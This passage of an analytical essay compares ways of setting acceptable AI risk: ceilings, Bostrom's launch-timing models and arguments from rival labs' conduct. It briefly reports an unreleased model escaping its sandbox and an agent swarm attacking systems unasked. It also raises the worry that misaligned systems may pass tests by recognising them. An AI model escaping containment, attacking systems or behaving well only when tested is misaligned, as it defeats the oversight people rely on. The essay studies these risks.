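They also think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide anything alone, so risk thresholds should "inform" decisions now and determine them only if the estimates improve. If an estimate were too high, for example, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto a release. But the company could keep a capability threshold that seemed too loose by its own estimates if the abilities in question were valuable enough or it had good reasons to distrust the estimates. This is sensible while the estimates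 are poor, but it means the number isn't yet a ceiling in the way it is in aircraft engineering.

Whoever sets the number has to make three difficult choices. One is how much harm the benefits justify. Maritime regulators used airline revenue to measure aviation's benefits, calculated the benefit per death, and applied the same ratio to ships. That wouldn't work well for AI, since revenue leaves out much of the value of scientific discoveries. Koessler and colleagues add that regulators should count benefits when they define a ceiling, even if nobody may cite those benefits later to excuse a breach. On this view, setting a ceiling also means weighing harms against benefits, but before anyone has a product to sell.

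Another choice is whether to loosen the limit when safety measures are expensive. The two-line system does not allow this for the worst risks, because cost only matters below the upper line.

The last question is whether it is worse to set the limit too strictly and sometimes block a safe system, or too loosely and sometimes let a dangerous one through. Koessler and colleagues favour a larger margin of safety when the harm is serious and irreversible, which implies a very large margin for extinction.

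In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity want regulators to act before good risk estimates are available. They ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err towards safety and take effect when a risk becomes "substantial", before it is "severe". For models that anyone will be able to download and modify, they suggest a threshold perhaps halfway to a human expert's ability. They also describe a stricter way to handle uncertainty, by comparing the limit with the top of the estimated range instead of the average. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success by about 2 percentage points on average, with an estimated range of 0 to 6. Under a limit of 5 points, the model would pass if judged by the average but fail if judged by the top of the range.

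They are also firmer about benefits: they think no benefit could justify accepting an intolerable risk. But they don't say what level of risk is intolerable, and their sample thresholds have "x%" and "y%" in place of numbers. They think governments should set the numbers after consulting widely, because companies and the public are willing to accept different levels of risk.

### Calculating the harm from misuse

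Anterola and colleagues try to supply some numbers. Their method for misuse applies the expected-harm formula in five main steps:

1. **Choose scenarios.** Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method, such as low-skilled criminals who trick people into giving up their passwords.
2. **Estimate the harm without AI.** For password theft they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of damage per success, which comes to $80 billion.
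3. **Estimate the harm that AI adds.** AI could lead to more attempts, more successes or more damage each time. If it raised the attempts to 84 million and the success rate to 11% (invented figures), the harm would be $92.4 billion, so AI would have added $12.4 billion.
4. **Choose key risk indicators.** These are test results that stand in for what attackers could do with the model. The main one for cyberattacks is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network.
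5. **Add up the expected harm.** They multiply the total added harm by a factor for who can use the model. The factor is 1 for public access, lower for vetted customers and possibly higher if anyone can download the model.

They applied this to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Public access would add about $68 billion of harm a year, compared with a reference level of $1 billion taken from the state laws on catastrophic risk. To get below that level, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. Keeping the model inside the company was the only option that clearly met the reference level.

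The researchers acknowledge that most of their inputs are their own guesses. The verdict on public access is more reliable than the exact figure because it holds across their whole range for existing cybercrime, from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. They also count no benefit from AI that helps defenders. About $50 billion of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing, where defensive AI is probably most useful, but the remaining $18 billion would still far exceed the limit.

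The weaker part is the $1 billion threshold. A generally useful model could easily add that much to the cost of cybercrime, and nobody chose the figure by asking how much extra cybercrime society should accept in return for better software. The calculation therefore leaves out the choice about benefits that Koessler and colleagues put first.

The method doesn't produce a number for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. They can't check these chances against experience, because there have been practically no successful sophisticated attacks in modern times. Companies' tests mostly measure knowledge, while the main obstacles are physical materials and hands-on skill. Anterola and colleagues conclude that experts must estimate how much AI helps at the stages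 where these obstacles arise before a threshold can be set.

They don't try to calculate expected harm from AI that automates AI research, because it could make many different dangers worse. Instead, they propose that extra safeguards should apply if a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than its earlier trend for three months. By their measure, progress up to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times faster than the trend.

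### Why companies use capability thresholds

Even for cyberattacks, where their analysis is most numerical, Anterola and colleagues don't recommend using the dollar figure to decide on a release. They propose capability thresholds instead. The lowest applies once a model can complete the whole simulated attack at all, which no model had done before 2026.

Risk is harder to measure than capability. A company can test whether its model completes an attack, but it can't test how many criminals would try one, how skilled they would be, or how quickly hospitals and banks would improve their defences. Koessler and colleagues accept this and want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. They would use computing power only to pick out the models that need a closer look, because it is easier to measure than capability but a weaker indicator of risk.

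Capability thresholds give no assurance that risk stays at an acceptable level, or at the same level for different dangers and companies. Companies that set them have mostly asked whether an ability could cause a disaster, and less often how likely it would be to do so. This can make a threshold too strict as well as too loose, since a dangerous ability may do little harm if attackers can't get access to the model.

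Two releases from April 2026 illustrate the inconsistency. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classed the model as "High" risk for cyberattacks and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic could still take precautions, but its policy didn't require any because of the model's cyber capabilities.

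Thresholds defined in words can also fail. In April 2026, Anthropic's policy set a threshold for models that "significantly help" experts to make new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. The company acknowledged that many existing models already met this threshold if it was read literally, but said that this reading didn't match the risk it had in mind and that it would probably revise the text. It may well be right, but because the policy doesn't state a level of risk, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision corrects the wording or weakens the commitment.

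### What the companies have promised

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the published safety policies of twelve companies. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that applies risk management to AI. They took 65 criteria from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power and scored each policy from 0% to 100% on each criterion. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. One researcher made the first assessment in each area, and two others checked for consistency. They gave discretionary phrases such as "we may consider" lower scores than firm commitments.

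| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

The right-hand column covers risk limits. Even a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score just 39% on risk limits, compared with 54% overall.

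No company stated what probability of a given severity of harm it would accept. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or did economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and xAI set a line for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion, but neither said how likely such an event would have to be before the company would stop. No company described how it chose its limits, and some policies let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor had already released something equally dangerous.

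These scores measure only written policies, so a company could score well while breaking detailed promises, and one with good habits would score badly if its policy was short. Stelling and colleagues also checked whether a policy contained a commitment, without judging whether it would work. SaferAI had helped to write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its policy that they had graded. The ranking may therefore not mean much, but the absence of a stated probability doesn't depend on how anyone weights the criteria. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also finds that new safety practices in AI often don't fit established risk management.

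### From one model to a whole strategy

Even if every company adopted a numerical ceiling on risk and kept to it, the ceiling would apply to one model at a time, while a strategy covers every model that anyone builds.

Nuclear power has the same gap, because the American limit on core damage applies to each reactor. If each of the world's roughly 440 reactors just met that limit, we should expect core damage somewhere about once every 23 years. People can accept that because they can clean up after an accident and make the other reactors safer.

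They couldn't do so after an existential catastrophe. Imagine a ceiling of one in a thousand on the chance that any one model causes such a catastrophe. If developers release 50 models a year for ten years, and the risks are independent, the total risk is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

although every developer has obeyed the rule every time. The real total could be lower, since similar models might all turn out to be safe. It could also be higher, because models can be more capable together than separately, and Raman and colleagues warn that tests of single models may miss this.

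The natural solution is to set a ceiling for the whole industry and divide it up. American regulators of rocket launches have done something similar on a small scale. They used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast), and they now allow 100 in a million for all three together. If Russell's one in 100 million per year covered all AI development and 50 models shared it equally, each could have a risk of one in five billion a year. But somebody would have to count the models, including those that companies use only internally, and be able to refuse to allow a fifty-first. No authority licenses AI models worldwide in the way that regulators license rocket launches. An industry-wide ceiling would therefore need much of the monitoring and enforcement that Barnett and Scher want for their off switch.

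Even a perfectly enforced ceiling on the risk from models would not cover some of the harms a strategy could cause. A US national project could pass every misuse test and still lead to war or lock-in. Setting a ceiling on those risks would require estimating the chance that a rival state attacks or that a future leader refuses to give up power, and testing the model can't produce either estimate.

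## The view that risk should be weighed against benefits

If a strict ceiling on risk delays superintelligence by 20 years, people will go on dying in the meantime of diseases that superintelligence might have cured. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the current number of deaths from all causes at about 170,000 a day, or roughly 62 million a year. Someone who weighs risk against benefits counts the deaths that superintelligence might have prevented on the same scale as the deaths AI might cause.

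The philosopher Nick Bostrom has spent much of his career warning about human extinction, including from AI. He now compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have an operation. The operation might kill the patient today, but without it they will probably die within months, and a success would give them many healthy years. Bostrom argues that Russian roulette is the wrong comparison, because a player who puts the gun down goes home unharmed. Whether to operate depends on how risky the surgery is, how long the patient would otherwise live, and whether a better surgeon might soon be available.

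Bostrom bases his calculations on a person-affecting view, which in his version counts only the interests of people alive now. He leaves future generations for later work, along with what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens and digital minds.

### Launching now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never build it. Each person has a constant chance m of dying in any year, so they live another 1/m years on average. The death rate is m₀ without superintelligence and m₁ after a successful launch, and the quality of life is q₀ and q₁ respectively.

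Never launching gives the average person q₀/m₀ quality-adjusted years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching gives (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching is therefore better when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Bostrom takes 40 years as the average remaining life today, roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that after a successful launch, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If quality of life stayed the same, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. If people gained only 20 years, it would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%.

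| Remaining life after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The 97% figure depends on valuing a year of life in the 31st century as much as one next year. Economists often apply a discount rate, which makes a benefit count for less the later it comes. At 3% a year, 40 more years of life are worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or 18.2 discounted years, and 1,400 years are worth only 32.6. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to 44%.

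In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic complained that the 1,400-year figure seemed arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. He had meant it to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk, and he said that his later models don't always recommend an immediate launch, even if people could live for a billion years. He is right that the exact number matters little once future years are discounted, since at a 3% rate a billion years are worth 33.3 discounted years, hardly more than 1,400 years are worth. But whether the extension is large still matters a great deal. With 60 years instead of 1,400, the same discount rate lowers the acceptable risk to 15%.

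The argument also requires the life extension to reach ordinary people. Another commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four and a half hours, which would justify almost no risk. But the acceptable risk would stay high even if success had only a 10% chance of bringing everyone 1,400 years and otherwise changed nothing. Life expectancy after a success would then be 176 years, and the acceptable risk without discounting would be 77%.

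The model also assumes that a failed launch kills everyone, and gives that outcome a value of zero. A failure could be worse, for example if it left large numbers of people in permanent servitude. If failure were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the acceptable risk would be about 49%.

### How long to wait

In practice people can also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom's next model supposes that this research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, it is p₀e^(−rt) after t years. The average person's life expectancy is then the years they can expect before the launch, plus 1,400 years multiplied by the chance that they live to see the launch and that it succeeds. The launch date that maximises this sum is

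t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

It follows that people should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), and then launch. Each year of waiting removes some of the remaining risk, but the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year. If safety progresses at 10% a year, the two effects balance when the risk is about 19%, because another year would then reduce the risk by about two percentage points, and about the same share of people would die while waiting.

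| Risk removed each year | Launch once the risk is | Wait from a 20% risk | Wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 12 months |

The waiting times come from Bostrom's table, and the risk levels at which to launch follow from his formula. Waits are longest when research progresses at a moderate rate. People should launch at almost any risk if research is very slow, because waiting gains so little. If research is very fast, they should wait until the risk is low, but they reach that point quickly.

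Bostrom then adds the discount rate, an improvement in the quality of life, and risk aversion. His estimate of risk aversion comes from health economics and implies that doubling the length of a life makes it only about 1.7 times as valuable. Each column below includes the changes from the column before it.

| Starting risk and yearly progress | Basic model | 3% discount rate | Life twice as good after launch | Risk aversion |
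|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% risk, 10% progress | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 50% risk, 10% progress | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% risk, 1% progress | None | 29 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 80% risk, 1% progress | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |

Discounting usually lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of the distant centuries people would gain. But if life after the launch is much better as well as longer, discounting can shorten the wait, since impatient people want the better life sooner. Still, at 10% progress and a 3% discount rate, even an infinitely good future wouldn't justify an immediate launch if the risk was above 34%, because waiting would improve the odds of reaching that future.

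These delays are modest, but the risks at launch are high. With all the refinements and 10% progress, anyone who starts at a risk of 20% or more would launch at a risk of between 18% and 22%, compared with Russell's ceiling of one in 100 million a year.

The model's constant death rate, however, overstates how many people would die during a short delay, because real people who have 40 years left on average mostly die towards the end of those 40 years. A rate of 2.5% a year means 200 million annual deaths among the world's eight billion people, more than three times the 62 million that Bostrom's own daily figure implies. If the death rate in his formula is 0.8%, which is close to the true one, people should wait until the risk is about 6% instead of 19%. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so the exact answer would lie somewhere in between, but a wait of eight months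 would become a wait of several years. This doesn't affect the choice between launching now and never launching, which depends only on total life expectancy.

### Fast development and a short pause

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers could then study that system and use it in their work. Progress would slow again once they had solved the easier problems.

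In one of his scenarios, the technology is five years away and research removes 5% of the risk each year until it arrives. The yearly rate then jumps to 70% for a little under four months, before dropping to 25% for a year, 5% for the next five years, and 2% after that. Researchers would nearly halve the risk during the first 1.3 years with the finished system, which would take more than 12 years at the earlier rate of 5% a year.

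The best pause in this scenario is about nine months if the risk starts at 20%, 1.3 years if it starts at 50%, and five years if it starts at 95%. If people could also speed up development, and the risk started at 20%, they should build the system at once and then pause for 1.3 years, advice Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch at a risk of about 10% instead of 9%, but four and a half years sooner.

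The advice depends on a jump in safety progress, which Bostrom gives reasons to expect but doesn't measure. It also depends on someone being able to pause at the right moment, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work underground. In the model, a finished system can't cause a catastrophe before its launch. That seems optimistic, given that an unreleased OpenAI model has escaped its sandbox. If powerful systems are dangerous while researchers are still studying them, people would have less reason to hurry to build them.

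A medical breakthrough without superintelligence would also change the length of the best pause. Suppose the system already exists, its risk is 80%, and safety progress follows the same pattern. Bostrom's best pause is then 6.3 years, but it would be 18 years if ordinary medicine had already brought death rates down to the 1,400-year level. One critic objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he admits it could greatly lengthen the best delay. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, and that expensive treatments would be hard to distribute worldwide. These are fair points, but he tries many rates of safety progress and could have tried some probabilities of better medicine as well.

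### Launching when the tests look good

In the models so far, people know how large the risk is. Bostrom drops this assumption in another model, where the risk of a new system is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut its risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails a test equals its current risk. After each result, they update their estimate of the risk and decide whether to launch or keep working.

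By the time of the first test, the average risk across the seven possibilities has fallen from 50% to 40%. The estimate drops to about 24% if the system passes and rises to about 64% if it fails. A single test separates terrible systems from tolerable ones quite well, but it can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

When tests are available, the best plan is a rule for responding to their results rather than a fixed launch date. In the scenario where the technology is five years away, tests lengthen the best pause from 1.3 years to an average of 3.2 and lower the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raise the average risk, because people can launch sooner when a system keeps passing.

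Bostrom notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. He also assumes that a more dangerous system is always more likely to fail them. If a misaligned system could recognise a test and behave well, as Barnett and Scher fear, passing several tests would be much weaker evidence that it is safe.

### Economic growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, the economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Jones finds that the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

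Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner use a standard formula for this in *The Economics of p(doom)*. If C is consumption as a multiple of what a person needs to survive, its value is

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

with death worth zero. The number θ measures the curvature, meaning how fast the value of extra consumption declines. (When θ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C.) If θ is 1 or less, u grows without limit as people get richer. If θ is above 1, u can never exceed 1/(θ − 1), however rich they become.

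Suppose people now consume ten times what they need to survive, and AI will either multiply their consumption by 1,000 or kill them all. They should accept the gamble if the risk of death is below 1 − u(10)/u(10,000), where u(c) is the utility of consuming c times what they need to survive and death has a utility of zero.

| θ | Highest acceptable risk | Highest acceptable risk for unlimited wealth |
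|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93% | 100% |
| 1 | 75% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 32% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% |

With θ at 2, people already have 90% of the value consumption could ever give them, so no amount of wealth would justify a risk above 10%. If they started at 100 times subsistence, the limit would be 1%, so richer societies have more reason to be careful.

Growiec and Prettner consider all four values of θ but prefer those above 1, which match most estimates of how people behave. They ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to remove the risk. They assume growth of 1.75% a year if humans keep making the important decisions. If AI systems take over those decisions, growth could approach the 20–30% a year at which computing power has historically grown, but humanity might die out, at once or much later.

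They find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk. If the risk can't be eliminated, the planner may prefer not to develop AI that could replace all human labour. This result can be reversed only in the unbounded versions, where θ is 1 or below, and the planner would still pay a large amount for safety in those cases.

This answer looks very different from Bostrom's, although both papers weigh risk against benefits. One reason is that Growiec and Prettner study consumption, whereas the main benefit Bostrom considers is a longer life. A thousandfold rise in income can't make a year a thousand times better if θ is above 1, but a longer life adds years that could each be as good as the last. Jones also finds that the acceptable risk is much larger if AI reduces mortality.

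The two papers also differ on what extinction would destroy. In Bostrom's, the average person loses their remaining 40 years of life. In Growiec and Prettner's, the planner loses the whole future of humanity, discounted at between 0.2% and 5% a year. A planner with a low discount rate has far more to lose, because a constant stream of benefits that lasts for ever is worth 500 years of those benefits at 0.2% and 20 years at 5%.

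Growiec and Prettner raise a further doubt about any comparison with surgery. If a million patients each have an operation with a 20% risk of death, about 800,000 of them survive and can have children. If everyone on Earth takes a single 20% risk together, there is a 20% chance that nobody survives. People might reasonably accept the first gamble and refuse the second. Growiec and Prettner add that nobody knows whether an individual's attitude to risk is the right guide for humanity, and that the decision may fall to a few political leaders and company heads who seem unusually willing to gamble.

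### What the calculations leave out

Many readers objected that the paper leaves out future generations. One compared it to advice for someone who doesn't want to die and is indifferent to killing others, and argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it could be one part of a more complex view, and that working out what each part implies is a normal way to do philosophy. He added that governments behave more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

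Even a little concern for the future greatly lengthens the optimal wait before launch. One commenter reran the basic model for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%. Immediate launch was no longer optimal in any of the cases in Bostrom's table, and every wait grew by at least four years.

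Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait even longer. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1%. If the calculation uses that figure instead of the individual death rate, they should launch once the risk falls to just under 1%, which would take about 29 years from a starting risk of 20%. Bostrom's short delays therefore come mainly from his choice of whose deaths to count, and much less from his method of weighing risks against benefits.

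People alive now also care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replies that concern for children and grandchildren favours a later launch, but concern for parents and grandparents favours an earlier one, so the two roughly cancel out. He thinks AI could help people understand the world by explaining it better than anyone does now. He says the desire for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of extinction, which he has put off. That seems a large omission, because existing people have this desire, and on a person-affecting view their preferences could count.

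Critics also worried about how others would use the 97% figure. A footnote in the paper allows the "probability of doom" to mean the expected share of humanity that dies. One commenter pointed out that, on this reading, the simplest model implies that killing 97% of people would be just barely worthwhile if it gave the other 3% a 1,400-year life. Bostrom replied that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable, only to show that life expectancy would rise at any risk below that. The simple model ignores inequality, and there may be moral reasons to treat a deliberate killing differently from allowing technology to progress. He also pointed out that the paper says it doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But the table containing the 97% figure is titled "Acceptable AI-risk", so the misreading is understandable.

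In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues that Bostrom uses the disclaimers to avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion. He thinks researchers are answerable for which questions they study first, especially if superintelligence might arrive before they finish the analysis they postponed. He fears that politicians or company leaders will treat the paper as a guide to policy. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, though he offers this as a guess, without survey evidence.

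Häggström's most important objection is that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, and nobody else dies if it fails. Häggström would not require everyone on Earth to agree to superintelligence, since that would amount to a ban, but he would ask for the agreement of a solid majority.

Bostrom's own analysis makes consent harder to ignore, because he accepts that the best launch date differs from person to person. By his basic formula, with a 50% starting risk and 10% progress, someone with ten years left to live should wait about four months, while someone with 60 years left should wait almost 13 years. He thinks people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain and less to lose from an early launch, so a society that gives extra weight to the worst off should move faster. He rejects the view that life beyond about 70 adds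 little value, a view that would favour a later launch. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

When another critic made a similar complaint about the patient's wishes, Bostrom said that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision no matter who makes it. He also said that the actual outcome will probably come from processes that are far from fully legitimate, so it is useful to ask which way people should try to nudge them. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculations, but it doesn't give the person with ten years left, or a company acting on their behalf, a right to impose the early date on the person with 60.

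## The view that risk should be compared with what rivals would do anyway

Bostrom's models treat humanity as a single patient who can decide when to have the operation. A company doesn't have that control, because its rivals may build superintelligence even if it refuses to. Some people therefore judge a company by whether the world is safer with it in the race than without it. By this standard, if the risk of catastrophe is 20% when the company stays out and 18% when it takes part, it should take part. A 10% ceiling on risk would forbid this, but if the ceiling bound only that company, the world would still face the 20% risk.

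### What taking part can change

Taking part can lower the risk in two ways. The company might build the decisive system first and be more careful than its rivals would have been, or its example might make the rivals more careful. It can also raise the risk, since another strong competitor makes everyone hurry. A simple formula for the net reduction is

q × (R − r) + (1 − q) × s − a

where q is the chance that the company gets there first, R is the risk if a rival does, r is the risk if the company does, s is how much safer its example makes the rivals, and a is the risk it adds by speeding everyone up.

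With the invented figures q = 40%, R = 20% and r = 15%, and no effect on rivals, the company's taking part lowers the total risk by 0.4 × 5 = 2 percentage points, to the 18% above. If its example also makes the rivals two points safer, the reduction grows to 3.2 points. But if its presence then adds four points by speeding up the race, the total risk is 20.8%, and the company should have stayed out.

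In the discussion under StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley supposes that things have about an 80% chance of going right if Anthropic builds quickly and about 60% if anyone else does. R − r is then 20 points, so even a 10% chance of Anthropic being first would reduce the risk by two points, and stopping alone looks like a bad bet. He bases the 80% on Amodei's public estimates of the chance of disaster, but the 60%, on which most of the argument depends, is only an illustration.

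### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei described Anthropic's approach as "a middle way" between staying out of AI development and building too fast. He argued that staying out would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, and that building too fast would be reckless. He relies mainly on Anthropic setting an example by showing that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that others compete with it on safety. He calls this a "race to the top".

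In his November essay, Amodei denies that this means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. Competition for staff also helps. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

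There is some evidence that other developers follow Anthropic's example. Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic publishing its own in September 2023. Some companies also built filters like Anthropic's to block bioweapons requests, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU now require developers to publish frameworks of this kind. The timing suggests that Anthropic had some influence, but the British government was also asking companies for safety policies that autumn, before its AI safety summit. A framework can also spread without making anyone much safer. The best of the policies that Stelling and colleagues graded two years later scored only about 35%.

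Amodei says that the leading company has the most influence on the others, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore drawing its rivals into two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top. He considers this a bad deal because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company in second place can still set an example, though a less powerful one. If so, a company that cared only about total risk might do better to stay slightly behind, where it would speed up the race less. But it would also be less likely to build the decisive system first, so the choice depends on how much safer its system would be than a rival's.

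### Rejecting a pause but asking for limits

Amodei gives three reasons for calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable": authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. Only the first compares Anthropic with its rivals. The second weighs risks against benefits, and the third is a judgement about the risk itself. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. This is consistent with the marginal test, because if every developer's system were equally deadly, R − r and s would both be zero, and Anthropic's presence would only speed up development.

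Amodei's September essay argued for slowing AI development without stopping it. That summer, AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside their organizations, that democratic countries and their companies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

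The November essay turns the plan into five principles for American law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises what they would require of companies at or near the frontier:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally;
- mandatory tests by the government or licensed third parties, with the power to block internal training as well as releases;
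- outside evaluators who have the same kind of access as employees, much like the supervisors that regulators place inside banks;
- a waiting period before a significantly more capable model can help to improve the next one;
- capability thresholds that block training or deployment unless safety and security have improved to match.

Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. He also thinks a company that obeys the rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

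These principles are stricter than what Amodei wanted a few months earlier. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft. He proposed that third parties test them for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and that the government be able to block the deployment of any model with unacceptable risks. By November he also wanted a power to block training.

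A law like this would work more like a risk ceiling than a comparison with rivals, since a model could fail no matter how dangerous other models were. Amodei can consistently want such a law while defending Anthropic by the marginal test, because the law would change what rivals do. If it restrained all of them, Anthropic could no longer argue that its own caution would only let someone worse take the lead.

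### The national version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the same reasoning to countries in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage and argued that the US and its allies had to build it before China. He also thought a large lead would make the technology safer, because the US could slow down at the most dangerous stage if it were a year or two ahead but would have to rush if it were only a month or two ahead.

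In *Three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori and several co-authors call the belief behind this argument the "dominance doctrine". This is the prediction that the first to build sufficiently advanced AI will be able to overcome everyone else's defences with little effort. They contrast it with an "extinction doctrine", the view that humanity will probably lose control of superintelligence, and a "replacement doctrine", the view that AI will automate much human work without remaking or ending civilisation.

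The dominance doctrine makes the alternative to winning look terrible, but it supports a race only if the winner can control what it builds. Suppose superintelligence has a 15% chance of escaping control whichever country builds it. If it stays under control, the chance of permanent tyranny is 20% if China builds it and 5% if the US does. An American planner who compares the two outcomes will prefer to race, and would do so even if the chance of losing control were 60%, because that risk is the same whoever wins. But this comparison leaves out the possibility that racing itself raises the risk of losing control. A Chinese planner could make the same calculation with the countries swapped.

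Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US can't just stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would matter so little. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume that the US would still control it. These are good reasons to question how much an American victory would differ from a Chinese one, but they don't show that there would be no difference.

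Even some supporters of a pause fall back on comparing risk with what rivals would do. If talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

### Anthropic's policy with and without a lead

Anthropic added the marginal test to its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under earlier versions, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause development and deployment, whatever other companies did, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

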